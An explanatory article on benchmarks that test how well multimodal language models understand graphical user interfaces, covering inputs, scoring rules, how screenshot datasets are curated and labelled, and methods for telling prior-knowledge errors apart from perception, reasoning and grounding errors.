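# Benchmarks for GUI understanding by multimodal language models: what they measure and how prior-knowledge errors are detected

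## Screens, models and the three things a GUI test can score

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, icons, buttons and menus through which a person operates software. A multimodal model (also called an MLLM or VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer questions about a screenshot or pick the next button to press. A GUI agent is a system in which such a model reads the screen and chooses clicks, typing and other actions, which a program carries out to complete a task.

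GUI understanding means knowing what the elements on a screen do, what state the screen is in and what an action will change. Benchmarks mostly test this with questions about screenshots. Answering correctly depends partly on what is visible and partly on prior knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training about applications and their conventions. For example, a gear icon usually opens the settings, but nobody could work that out from the drawing alone. A model whose knowledge is missing, out of date or carried over from a different app can read every word on a screen correctly and still choose the wrong button.

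### What the model receives

A model can receive an app's screen as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text is usually the accessibility tree, a description of on-screen elements that the platform provides to assistive software such as screen readers, and often to agents too. A button's entry might include its type, its label, the corners of its bounding box and whether it is enabled. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for phone agents, provides both a full-resolution screenshot and an accessibility tree. On the web, a page's HTML can serve as the text.

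The tree is often unreliable, although it is already text and its boxes give exact positions. *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of desktop software, describes accessibility trees as often inconsistent and incomplete. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that trees and HTML differ between platforms and can be excessively long. *ScreenQA* (Hsiao, Zubach and colleagues, 2022) reports a related problem on phones. Of the some 66,000 Android screenshots collected for its questions, about 13,000 had a recorded tree of the app's components that did not match the main content of the picture. Both MMBench-GUI and ScreenQA use only the screenshot.

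Many agents combine screenshots with the accessibility tree. Software takes the element boxes from the tree, draws a numbered label on each element in the screenshot and gives the marked image to the model, which can then reply "tap 14" instead of giving coordinates. The agent in *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses such marked screenshots. The choice of input changes what a test measures. A model that receives the tree may find the words "Currency: EUR" in it without having to interpret the icon beside them, and a model that replies with label numbers doesn't have to work out an element's position.

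### Observing, deciding, acting

An agent repeats one short cycle until it stops. Wang and colleagues write it in a form that, leaving out a term for the applications involved, comes to

$$(A_t, P_t) = \mathrm{Agent}(\mathit{ins}, V_t, H_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(A_t, P_t).$$

At step $t$, the agent takes the user's instruction $\mathit{ins}$, the current screen $V_t$ and the history $H_t$ of earlier screens and actions. It outputs an action $A_t$ with parameters $P_t$, such as a tap and its coordinates. The environment $\mathrm{Env}$, which is the running phone or computer, carries out the action and returns the next screen. The cycle ends when the agent signals that it has finished or given up, or when it reaches a step limit (15 or 50 steps in the MMBench-GUI experiments).

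A hypothetical travel app lists hotel prices in euros, and a user wants an agent to switch them to yen. The currency setting is behind a small globe icon at the top right. The agent receives a screenshot of the hotel list and taps the globe. The next screenshot shows a panel with language and currency settings, so the agent taps the currency row, scrolls to the yen, selects it, and taps "Apply". When the hotel list shows prices in yen, the agent stops. Some agents use one model for all of this, while others use a general-purpose model to decide on an action, such as "tap the globe icon", and a second model trained to turn that phrase into coordinates.

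### One task, three scores

A tester can score three different things here.

In the travel app example, understanding means knowing what the globe icon does. MMBench-GUI tests this with multiple-choice questions about a screenshot, each with four to six options and exactly one correct answer. The options for the globe might be a map of nearby hotels, a translation of the page, the language and currency panel, and the company's website. Someone who knew globe icons only from other apps could reasonably pick any of the four. The model doesn't operate the interface, and its answer is scored as correct if it matches the key.

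Wang and colleagues weight each right answer by $(m-1)/m$, where $m$ is the number of options, so a right answer earns 0.75 with four options and about 0.83 with six. Under that rule a faultless model could not score above 83.3%, but one model's reported score on iPhone screens is 83.57%, so the team may not have applied the rule exactly as printed. The scores are safer for ranking models than for estimating the share of questions answered correctly.

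Grounding is finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, most of them from professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. An expert drew a box around each target, and an answer is correct if the model's predicted point falls inside the box. If the model predicts a box instead, the centre of that box counts as its point. Suppose the target is a globe icon that occupies the pixels from 980 to 1,050 across and 110 to 180 down. A tap at (1012, 140) would be correct. A tap at (960, 140) would miss by 20 pixels and score no better than one at the bottom of the screen. Targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, equivalent to a square about 38 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 display.

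Task success measures whether the app ended up set to yen. AndroidWorld runs 116 tasks in 20 working Android apps and checks the state of the device afterwards. If the task was to send a text message, the checking code looks for that message to that number in the phone's message database. If the task was to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app, each half earns half a point. The task success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. Rawles and colleagues prefer checking the end state to comparing each step with a human demonstration because there are often several good ways to reach the same result. For the travel app, a check would read only the stored currency setting.

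Understanding and grounding overlap more than these definitions suggest, and how much depends on the wording of the instruction. To follow "Tap the globe icon at the top right", a model mostly needs to find the icon on the screen. "Change the currency of the prices" has the same target, but the model must first know that the globe leads to the currency setting. Nayak and colleagues separate the two by using one set of queries that name an element and another that describe its function, such as "Save the current document or data". MMBench-GUI makes a similar split. On Windows screens, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate interfaces, found 78.6% of targets from a description of their appearance and position and 51.8% from a description of their function. When a model misses on a functional query, it may have chosen the wrong control or chosen the right one and clicked outside it, and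 the point-in-box score is zero either way.

### Passing one and failing another

A model can correctly answer in the quiz that the globe icon opens the language and currency panel, and then tap 20 pixels to the left of the icon. It can also tap the globe icon accurately when told to, but answer in the quiz that the icon opens a map.

Models that do better on understanding questions can do much worse on grounding. In the MMBench-GUI results of mid-2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 60% on the easy understanding questions and 2.87% on grounding, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored about 40% on the same questions and 74% on grounding. Both models are now old, and the figures are useful here only because they show this reversal. The answer format may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues had trouble extracting a clear choice from some models' quiz replies and wrote extra parsing code, and a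 model with little training in writing pixel coordinates will do badly on grounding even if it perceives the screen correctly. Still, formatting alone probably doesn't explain such a large reversal.

An agent can also have both abilities and fail the task. It might find the globe, open the panel and select the yen, but leave without tapping "Apply", or it might change the currency in a filter that affects only the current search. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned 39 quiz questions into tasks to carry out, and the models tested failed most of the tasks whose questions they had answered correctly.

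An agent can also succeed without understanding the interface when a test checks only the end state. It could tap every icon in turn until a list of currencies appeared, or avoid the graphical interface altogether. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks on Linux, and found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands in a terminal. In roughly another 30%, typed commands and short Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. A high OSWorld score is therefore good evidence that a model can get things done on a computer, but weaker evidence that it knows what the buttons do.

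### Why understanding got a test of its own

Suppose the agent fails and the prices are still in euros. It may have mistaken the globe for a map, missed the icon, failed to tap "Apply", or run out of steps after a pop-up covered the screen. The task score is zero in every case. Wang and colleagues' main criticism of earlier benchmarks is that each measured either location or the final result, so nobody could tell which ability had decided the outcome.

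A failure may come from the test rather than the agent. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks contain serious errors. In one task, the instruction is to find rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" of the next month, but the checking code also requires an unstated time of noon on both days. People fail some of these tests too, and the human success rate on AndroidWorld was 80%.

The cause of a failure matters because the remedies differ. When the MMBench-GUI team paired GPT-4o with a separate grounding model, its success rate on single-application tasks rose from 9.35% to 26.60% at the 50-step limit. A grounding model helps an agent that knows which icon it wants but can't click it accurately. It wouldn't help an agent that mistakes the globe icon for a map, because the agent would still choose the wrong icon. A higher success rate doesn't establish the cause either, since success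 rates depend heavily on the tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) reported success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 of 83.5% on short desktop tasks and 20.6% on long workflows.

The screens needed for a separate test had been available for years. *Rico* (2017) gathered more than 72,000 unique screens from over 9,700 Android apps for research on app design. According to *Can good design be cost-effective?*, a news article from the University of Illinois's Siebel School, the team hired 13 crowd workers to use the apps for five months through a web browser linked to about ten phones, then had software explore the less common screens. The collection was later used for more than its original purpose, and *An Early Rico Retrospective* mentions numerous research projects based on it. Other groups wrote captions for single controls and summaries of whole screens. ScreenQA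 then added about 86,000 question-and-answer pairs to Rico's screens, to fill the gap between datasets about single components and tests of whole tasks. The answers appear on the screen, such as a price or the selected ringtone, so the questions test reading far more than knowledge of what a control would do. *GUI-World* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moved from still images to video, with six kinds of GUI scenario and eight types of question. It found that the models of the day struggled with changing content unless they also had hand-marked key frames or a record of earlier operations.

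Benchmarks that test knowledge directly followed within months. In May 2025 Xie and colleagues published GUI-KRB, which uses 500 samples from 43 mobile apps to test whether a model knows what a given control does. GUI Knowledge Bench came out that October and was revised in February 2026. All such tests depend on correctly labelled screens, and labelling them has proved difficult. In *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) returned to labelling by hand because Rico's automatic annotations do not always match the visible layout. Although their annotators knew interface design, reviewers still had to correct about 14% of the first labels.

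## How curated screenshots become a benchmark

Anyone who builds a test from screenshots has to choose the apps, capture their screens, remove near-duplicates, mark an element to ask about, write the questions, check the answers and choose a scoring method. Each choice can affect the scores, and some can change which model ranks first. Three benchmarks divided this work differently between people and models. For MUIAnno, people chose, captured and labelled every screen. For level 1 of MMBench-GUI, the understanding questions, people collected the screenshots and a language model wrote the questions. For *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), which tests whether models understand what the parts of a screen do, a model drafted the labels, people corrected them and the model then revised its text.

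### Choosing the apps

For MUIAnno, Parvez and colleagues chose 38 apps from a list supplied by Apple's App Store search service. The apps cover 17 store categories, including shopping, education, finance and social media, and each supplied about 20 to 30 of the 1,000 screens. Spreading the choice over categories keeps one style of app from dominating, but 38 apps is still a small sample. Screens from the same app share icons, menus and layout habits, so a model with prior knowledge of that app has an advantage on all of them. The effective sample size for apps in general is therefore closer to 38 than to 1,000.

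Wang and colleagues chose widely used apps and websites for MMBench-GUI. That makes sense for a test of everyday use, but people write most about popular apps, so these apps probably appear often in a model's training data. The model's score would then overstate how well it can handle less common software, such as a small clinic's booking system.

Popularity also depends on the country. At least 11 of the 20 Android sources that Wang and colleagues list are Chinese services, such as Douyin, Weibo and Zhihu, which could favour models trained on more Chinese material. The best model in the original results, the Chinese InternVL3-72B, beat GPT-4o by 24 points on the easy Android questions, but the Chinese apps can't explain most of that gap. It also led by 25 points on iPhone screens, where the listed sources include Spotify, GitHub and Outlook, and by 17 points on Linux, where they include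 GIMP and LibreOffice.

### Capturing the screens

Parvez's team explored each app by hand on an iPhone 11 and saved screenshots of sign-up, menus, browsing and forms. A person can complete forms that need sensible input, but the choice of screens then depends on that person's judgment of what is representative. Automated crawlers collect far more screens but tend to stop where an app requires a password.

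Recordings of agents at work are another source. In *Mobile-Agent-v3*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let their model, GUI-Owl, carry out tasks on virtual phones and computers while the system records each screen and action. Other models then judge the recordings, and the team keeps the successful ones for training. A benchmark built this way would over-represent screens that the agent could already reach and handle. Tutorial videos are biased in a different way, because they mostly show a task that somebody thought worth explaining, done without mistakes, in whatever version of the app existed at the time.

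The easiest way to collect screenshots is to reuse older datasets. *AutoGUI-v2* draws on six, taking 271 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, 250 from a set of desktop screens, 120 from each of three collections of recorded tasks and app screens, and all 1,856 from MMBench-GUI. About two-thirds of its source screenshots come from MMBench-GUI, so it inherits that benchmark's bias toward popular apps. If the two benchmarks rank models similarly, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate screenshots. Old public screenshots may also be in a model's training data.

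### What "curated" leaves out

People who curate screenshots tend to keep tidy ones. They leave out login walls, adverts and half-loaded pages because questions about them often have no settled answer. Teams that select apps by popularity also exclude rare ones. Personal content is left out because nobody can publish a stranger's inbox or bank balance, so the accounts shown are usually new or nearly empty.

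Some teams document these exclusions. The guidelines for *MPR-GUI* (2025), a multilingual test with questions about interfaces, exclude samples with blurred or cut-off elements and questions that need insider knowledge of an app. Wang and colleagues started with 967 candidate tasks for agents to carry out in running software. They removed about 18 and repaired about 13 because of required logins, unstable websites, content that changed over time, or crashes. This is reasonable because a broken website would otherwise count as a model's failure.

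The exclusions are incomplete. MUIAnno has labels for loading spinners and the grey placeholder blocks shown while a page loads, and AutoGUI-v2's categories include cookie banners. Still, a user of the travel app might find a discount offer covering the globe icon, or a header that hasn't loaded yet. The user should then close the offer or wait, but questions about a fully loaded, unobstructed screen don't test whether a model knows to do this.

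### Dropping near-copies

A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a short string of bits that records its coarse pattern of light and dark, so nearly identical screenshots get nearly identical strings. A program compares the strings and drops any screenshot whose string differs from an earlier one in fewer than a chosen number of bits.

The cut-off for treating images as duplicates is harder to choose for interfaces than for photographs. Two screenshots of a settings page that differ only in one switch would probably count as copies, even though a question may be about the state of that switch. A stricter cut-off would keep both, but it would also keep twenty views of the same news feed.

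MUIAnno's description includes no such step, and its 27,367 labelled elements include repeated occurrences of the same control, so a tab bar that appears on 25 screens of one app counts 25 times. MMBench-GUI has a similar overlap by design, with three level 1 questions on each of 1,194 screenshots, or 3,582 in total. A model that misreads one unusual screen can answer all three questions wrong, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 3,582 independent questions.

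### Marking the target

Six annotators with one to ten years of design experience labelled MUIAnno. They drew a tight box around every visible element, about 27 per screen, and gave it one of 36 types such as button, switch or search bar. An icon inside a button got its own box. Reviewers then moved boxes, changed types and added elements that the first annotator had missed. The correction rate of about 14% comes from these changes.

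When the team drew up the 36 types, it merged or dropped any that were rare, ambiguous or hard to label consistently. This made the labels cleaner, but unusual controls are the ones that most require knowledge of a particular app. The types also don't record specific functions. The globe and the gear are both labeled as icons, so MUIAnno tests whether a model can find and classify what is on a screen, but barely tests whether it knows what a given icon does.

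To label functions, AutoGUI-v2 first has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divide a screenshot into regions such as toolbars and sidebars, describe what each is for, and mark those that could be divided further. This process repeats on the marked regions until none remain. A separate run of Gemini checks that the box around each region contains all of it with little extra space. If too many boxes fail, the first model tries again, up to three times. The team then corrects the boxes by hand, Gemini revises the descriptions to match, and people check the new text. This produced 3,710 regions at an estimated model cost of about a dollar per screenshot. To find single elements, AutoGUI-v2 uses a detection program called OmniParser-v2 instead of Gemini.

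The team sorted regions and elements that look alike but do different things into groups of two to five, and picked its targets from these groups rather than at random. A model can't succeed by recognising a familiar shape, which makes the questions more informative. But because the targets aren't a random sample, a score of 70% doesn't imply that the model understands 70% of the buttons on an ordinary screen.

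### Writing questions and wrong options

The AutoGUI-v2 team made 2,753 tasks from those groups. In 1,518 of them, the model has to find the right place from a description of its function, for example "Which region should you interact to switch workspaces?" The other 1,235 are multiple-choice questions that highlight a region or element and ask what will happen after an action such as a double-click. Some wrong options describe what would happen if the action were performed on a look-alike from the same group, and others are functions picked at random from elsewhere on the screen.

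What a question measures depends largely on its wrong options. Suppose a question asks what the travel app's globe icon does, and the options are to open the language and currency panel, start a phone call, delete the account or print the page. A model could find the answer by elimination. If the wrong options included showing a map of nearby hotels and translating the page, the model would have to know more about the icon. Question writers can also give the answer away through the wording or length of the options, and some questions can be answered without the screenshot.

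For MMBench-GUI level 1, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 write one easy, one medium and one hard question about each screenshot. They instructed it to make the wrong options plausible and not to name the app. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked every question and rewrote the faulty ones, o3 repeated this step, and people inspected a sample.

The checking prompt rejects any question that needs knowledge from outside the screenshot. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the globe question, since nothing on the screen shows what the icon opens. One published example labeled "hard" asks which action a calendar's right-click menu offers, and its explanation simply refers to what the menu shows. Level 1 therefore mainly tests whether a model can read and interpret screens. Prior knowledge can help, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacked it.

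Claude also assigned the difficulty labels, and the checking models were instructed not to reject a question just for being slightly mislabelled. "Hard" is therefore a model's rating, which may have little to do with how many people or models get the question wrong.

### When the question writer also takes the test

A model that writes a test can bias it in its own favour, even if no one intends it. It tends to pick the kinds of detail it handles well and to phrase the correct option as it would phrase an answer. Its mistakes also enter the answer key. If the model mistook the travel app's globe for a map and no reviewer noticed, "a map" would be marked correct, and models with similar training would be the most likely to choose it.

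Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found such a bias in machine translation and open-ended chat, strong enough that each model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the others. The bias came partly from writing the test and partly from marking it, and more varied source texts removed only some of it. Multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key avoid bias in marking but not in writing. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias, but found that some models did worse than expected on model-written tests. Neither study used questions about screenshots.

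The evidence for self-bias in interface benchmarks is mixed. Claude 3.7 drafted the MMBench-GUI questions and came last of seven models at every level, with 39% on the easy questions. This seems to count against self-bias, but the low scores may partly reflect replies that the scoring code couldn't parse, since a model that can write questions about a screenshot is unlikely to fail so many of its own for lack of understanding. OpenAI's GPT-4o came fourth at every level, even though two other OpenAI models had revised the questions.

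AutoGUI-v2 gives slightly more support to the worry. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the descriptions, came first on the multiple-choice questions about elements, with 70.3% against 66.9% for the runner-up, and third on the questions about regions. AutoGUI-v2 also describes the same elements both by function and by appearance. Nearly every model found fewer elements from the functional descriptions than from the descriptions of appearance, but Gemini found more, 67.7% against 55.5%. This may be because Gemini handles its own wording well, or because it reasons well about purpose and poorly about appearance. A better test would have two models write questions about the same screens and compare each model's rank on both sets.

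### Checking the labels

One way to check a label is to have several people answer independently. For *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about interfaces, five annotators judged whether each of 196 instructions was unambiguous, and the team dropped the 11 that fewer than three accepted. The annotators also chose between the target and a decoy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.94 on the first question and 0.79 on the second. MUIAnno reports no agreement figure. Its 14% counts only the errors that reviewers caught, and the number they missed is unknown.

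Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 900 of their level 1 questions by hand after all three models had processed them. They discarded 9.45% and reworded another 4.78%. Typical faults were a phrase like "the button on the left" for a screen with several such buttons, a question about something not visible, and answer options that were all correct but differed in detail. If the other 2,682 questions were faulty at the same rate, about 250 of them should also have been discarded.

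The annotated boxes also contain errors. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) reports that the second version of ScreenSpot, an earlier grounding benchmark, changed the annotations of 11.3% of its samples to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. For *VenusBench-GD* (2025), annotators inspected 500 samples from each of six grounding benchmarks without knowing which benchmark each sample came from, and badly placed boxes were the most common fault in all six. The same paper cites another team's estimate that about 23.3% of samples in existing grounding datasets have annotation problems. These rates aren't directly comparable because the teams defined faults differently.

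Label errors do the most damage when researchers study a model's failures, as they must when looking for wrong beliefs. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 might have the wrong answer in the key. A model that gets 90% of the other 950 right fails 95 of them. If it also answers the 50 mislabeled questions correctly, those are scored as errors too, so about a third of its 145 recorded errors are mistakes in the key. For a model that gets 98% of the correctly labeled questions right, the share is 50 out of 69, nearly three-quarters. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this kind of concentration in vision benchmarks that keep the items models fail, and that it grows as the selection becomes stricter.

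Cleaning can also remove useful questions. Under the *MPR-GUI* guidelines, annotators must revise or remove any question on which two of them disagree. Some of those questions are bad, but others may concern a control that confuses people until they have used the app, and these would be worth keeping in a test of prior knowledge.

### Choosing a score

In MUIAnno's own experiment, a model must list every element on the screen with its type and box. An answer counts if the type is right and the predicted box has an overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a 40-pixel square icon, a box of the right size that sits 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low has an overlap of only 0.39, so it fails even though a click at its centre would still hit the icon.

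The final score, F1, combines the share of listed elements that are correct with the share of real elements the model listed. GPT-5.4 scored 0.70, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.55, while the two open models scored below 0.45. F1 doesn't distinguish between missed elements, loose boxes and wrong types, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean GPT-5.4 misunderstands 30% of a screen.

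A rule that accepts any click inside the box is more forgiving, but it can still reject good answers. For example, clicking the words beside a checkbox often ticks it too. *Right Click, Wrong Box* examined this rule by comparing what clicks do, and found such equivalent clicks much more often on web pages than on other platforms.

Scores on AutoGUI-v2's regions depend heavily on the measure used. Gemini placed the centre of its answer inside the correct region 77.6% of the time, but its average overlap with the correct box was only 20.5%. The table gives the share of correct answers. Where the model had to find something from its function, an answer counts as correct if its centre falls inside the target.

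| Model | Finding a region | Describing a region | Finding an element | Describing an element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 88.1 | 3.8 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 84.0 | 6.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.4 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 61.3 |

According to AutoGUI-v2, open models trained on interface data are good at finding regions, while commercial models are good at describing them, which here means choosing the right outcome from a list. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B fit that account. But Gemini did well at both, as did GLM-4.5V, an open model that found 84.6% of regions and correctly described 86.8%. All of these models date from 2025, so the pattern matters more here than the ranking.

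GPT-5 found only 3.8% of the elements from descriptions of their function, but it also found only 4.8% from descriptions of their appearance. Its trouble was mostly in pointing, so the 3.8% doesn't show that it knew the function of so few elements. Qwen3-VL-32B can point, so its drop from 80.7% with descriptions of appearance to 71.1% with descriptions of function is a better guide to how much harder it is to find elements by function.

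The team also concludes that all models struggle with uncommon actions. The results for finding elements offer some support, since Qwen3-VL-32B found 71.5% of the targets for a left-click but only 34.5% of those for a drag. The multiple-choice results do not suggest that less common actions are harder to understand. Gemini predicted the outcome of 80% of right-clicks and 66% of ordinary left-clicks, and GPT-5 also did better on right-clicks and drags than on left-clicks, though the right-click figures rest on only a few dozen questions.

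### When the hard questions are easier

Scores that Ye and colleagues published for GUI-Owl in August 2025 cast doubt on MMBench-GUI's difficulty levels. The smaller of GUI-Owl's two versions scored 84.5% on the easy questions, 86.9% on the medium and 90.9% on the hard. *GUI-CIDER* (2026), a method for teaching models about interfaces before they learn to operate them, later produced a model whose scores fall as the labelled difficulty rises.

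| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 57.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 67.5 | 64.6 |
| InternVL3-72B | 79.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 84.5 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 92.8 | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| GUI-CIDER-8B | 94.7 | 92.0 | 91.8 |

With nearly 1,200 questions per level, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so GUI-Owl-7B's rise of 6.4 points is probably real. Ye's team doesn't explain the rise. The hard questions may have longer, more detailed options, which could make the right one easier to spot, or GUI-Owl's training may have suited those questions. Either way, the levels don't have the same order of difficulty for every model. Models can still be compared within a level, but a model's fall or rise between levels shows little about how deeply it understands.

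The table also mixes two scales. On macOS, where each level has 84 questions, GUI-Owl-7B's scores correspond exactly to 71, 74 and 81 right answers, so they are plain percentages. The scores for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-72B come from Wang's team, which reduced the credit for each right answer according to the number of options. *GUI-CIDER* repeats the mixture, and *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) also treats level 1 as plain accuracy. If Wang's team applied its formula as printed, InternVL3-72B must have answered about 95% of the easy questions correctly to score 79.2, well above GUI-Owl-7B's 84.5%. But the team may not have applied the formula exactly, so nobody can convert the figures with confidence. Ye and colleagues' claim that GUI-Owl substantially outperformed all earlier models therefore doesn't follow from these numbers.

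The faults that Wang's team found in its own questions also matter more when scores are above 90%. If about 7% of the answer key is still doubtful, the gap between a score of 92% and one of 95% may depend on which model happens to match the doubtful answers.

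## What counts as a prior-knowledge error

A prior-knowledge error is a wrong answer about an interface that a model gives because its prior knowledge is missing, outdated or wrongly carried over from other software. An error counts only if the right knowledge would have prevented it, since a model that knows nothing about an app can still fail for another reason, such as misreading a label. GUI-KRB's "prior knowledge error rate" is broader because it counts every wrong answer on one of the benchmark's tasks, whatever the cause.

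In the travel app, a model might have learned nothing about what the globe icon opens. It might have learned an older version of the app, in which the currency setting was on the account page, and go there. Or it might have learned from other apps that globe icons open a map, and predict that this one does too.

The wrong answer is often the best clue to the kind of error. If it was right for an earlier version of the app, the model's knowledge is probably out of date. If it would be right in most similar apps, the model has probably carried over a convention. An answer that was never right anywhere looks more like a guess. These kinds overlap, since a model that expects a globe icon to open a map also doesn't know what the icon does in this app, but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. Newer training data should help with outdated knowledge, but more examples of ordinary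 apps could make the model more likely to expect a convention that this app breaks.

### Errors that look the same from outside

Three other kinds of error can produce the same wrong tap.

| Error | What happens in the travel app | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The model sees the globe but believes that it opens a map | A sentence about what the globe opens |
| Perception | The model takes the small globe for a clock | A larger or sharper picture |
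| Reasoning | The model knows the steps but taps "Apply" before choosing the yen | The steps in the right order |
| Grounding | The model chooses the globe but taps 20 pixels to its left | A numbered label to choose instead of coordinates |

In the GUI-explorer paper, Xie and colleagues sort the failures of phone agents into perceptual errors, reasoning errors and missing knowledge. They have no grounding category, perhaps because their agent picks elements by number.

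An example of a reasoning error from Xie and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify errors. An agent had to replace a contact's last name with "Three", but it added "Three" after the old name instead of deleting the old name first. The researchers think the agent missed the difference between editing and overwriting. But the agent would have made the same mistake if it had wrongly assumed that typing replaces existing text, which would be a prior-knowledge error.

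### Four apps

In the clearest recorded case, an agent searched for Booking.com's currency setting under "Preferences" until it ran out of steps, but the setting was under "Payment details". Xie and colleagues classify this as missing knowledge. The agent was probably also following a convention from other apps, many of which would put such a setting under "Preferences". Poor searching made the failure worse, because a person who didn't know the app would eventually have tried another menu.

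Pinduoduo, a large Chinese shopping app, provides an equally clear but hypothetical example. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it has no shopping cart, so customers buy one item at a time. An agent that knew shopping apps from Amazon or Temu might carry over their convention and look for a cart to collect three items. Xie and colleagues use Pinduoduo to illustrate how much apps differ, not as a failure they observed.

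GPT-4o's error on an icon in QQ Music, a Chinese music app, could be a prior-knowledge error or a perception error. The model misidentified the icon that starts song recognition. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the variety of app designs and point out that people who know the app read the icon correctly. Missing knowledge is the likelier explanation, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o could make out the drawing. A tester could check by asking it to describe the icon's shape before asking what the icon does.

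The error in the dictionary app is the hardest to classify. An agent had to save a word in the Merriam-Webster app, where a solid icon showed that the word was already saved. The agent pressed the icon anyway, which removed the word from the saved list. Xie and colleagues call this a perceptual error because they think the agent failed to tell a solid icon from a hollow one. But the agent may have seen that the icon was solid without knowing what that meant, which would be a prior-knowledge error. That seems less likely, because many apps use solid and hollow icons this way and GPT-4o had probably learned the convention. The agent may also have seen the solid icon, known the convention and still pressed it because the instruction was to save the word, which would be a reasoning error.

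### Supplying the missing fact

The definition implies a test for cases like these. The tester adds only one true sentence, containing the missing fact, to a question that the model got wrong, then asks the same model again with the same screenshot. If the answer is now right, missing knowledge probably caused the error. For the dictionary app, the sentence could be "A solid icon means that the word is already saved." If the agent still presses the icon, it has probably misread the icon or reasoned badly.

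The added sentence must not state the answer. If the question is what the globe does, almost any model could pass by copying "the globe opens the currency panel". A better question requires the model to use that fact, such as where to tap to see prices in yen. For QQ Music, the tester could describe the song-recognition icon in words and have the model find it on the screen, so a model that couldn't recognize the icon visually would still fail.

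A hint can also help by directing the agent's attention. The sentence about solid icons might lead the agent to look more closely at the icon, which would correct a perception error. A second run could test this with a hint that leaves out the fact, such as "Look closely at the icon beside the word." If the agent then succeeds, it already had the knowledge it needed.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some answers change by chance. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers, supplying the relevant facts corrects 60, while supplying unrelated sentences of the same length corrects 15. Only about 45 of the corrections should count as evidence of missing knowledge. The test can also miss prior-knowledge errors. If a model both lacks a fact and misreads the screen, supplying the fact alone won't correct its answer.

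### Rewriting the instructions

An experiment with OSWorld-G, a test of grounding in desktop software, comes close to this design. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025; not the GUI-explorer team) wrote two instructions for each of 564 samples. The original instruction could require some knowledge of the software. The second relied on features such as colour and shape, so that a reader with almost no experience of graphical interfaces could follow it. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar.

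In *GTA1*, Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) later reported the same comparison for newer models, including two of their own. The first four rows of the table come from the OSWorld-G team and the last four from *GTA1*. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.5 | 59 |
| JEDI-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 |
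| JEDI-7B | 54.1 | 63.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 52.8 | 64.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 59.6 | 70.2 |
| GTA1-7B | 55.1 | 67.7 |
| GTA1-32B | 65.2 | 72.2 |

Every model in the table improved by about 7 to 13 points. The table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro because the two papers report different scores for it on the rewritten instructions, 47 and 57.5.

GTA1-7B's percentages correspond to 311 correct answers with the original instructions and 382 with the rewritten ones. The model failed all 54 samples in which the requested item isn't on the screen, with both wordings. On the other 510, its errors fell from 199 to 128, a drop of 36%.

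Missing knowledge probably caused less than 36% of those errors, because the rewritten instructions changed more than one thing. The funnel instruction supplies the fact that the filter button has a funnel on it, but it also gives the button's position, which would help even a model that already knew the icon. The category scores in GTA1 imply that 19 of the 71 additional right answers came from fine manipulation, which includes tasks such as placing the cursor between two particular characters. On those tasks, clearer wording probably helped more than knowledge of the software. A stricter experiment would keep the original instruction and add only that the filter button has a funnel icon.

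Xie, Deng and colleagues also conclude that small models can already locate things well enough and that much of what they still lack may be background knowledge. Their JEDI-7B scored 3 points below the much larger UI-TARS-72B with the original instructions and matched it with the rewritten ones. Three points is only about 17 samples, so this is weak evidence by itself. The GTA1 models give the conclusion some support, since the larger one led the smaller by 10.1 points on the original instructions but only 4.5 on the rewritten ones. However, they started from different base models, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

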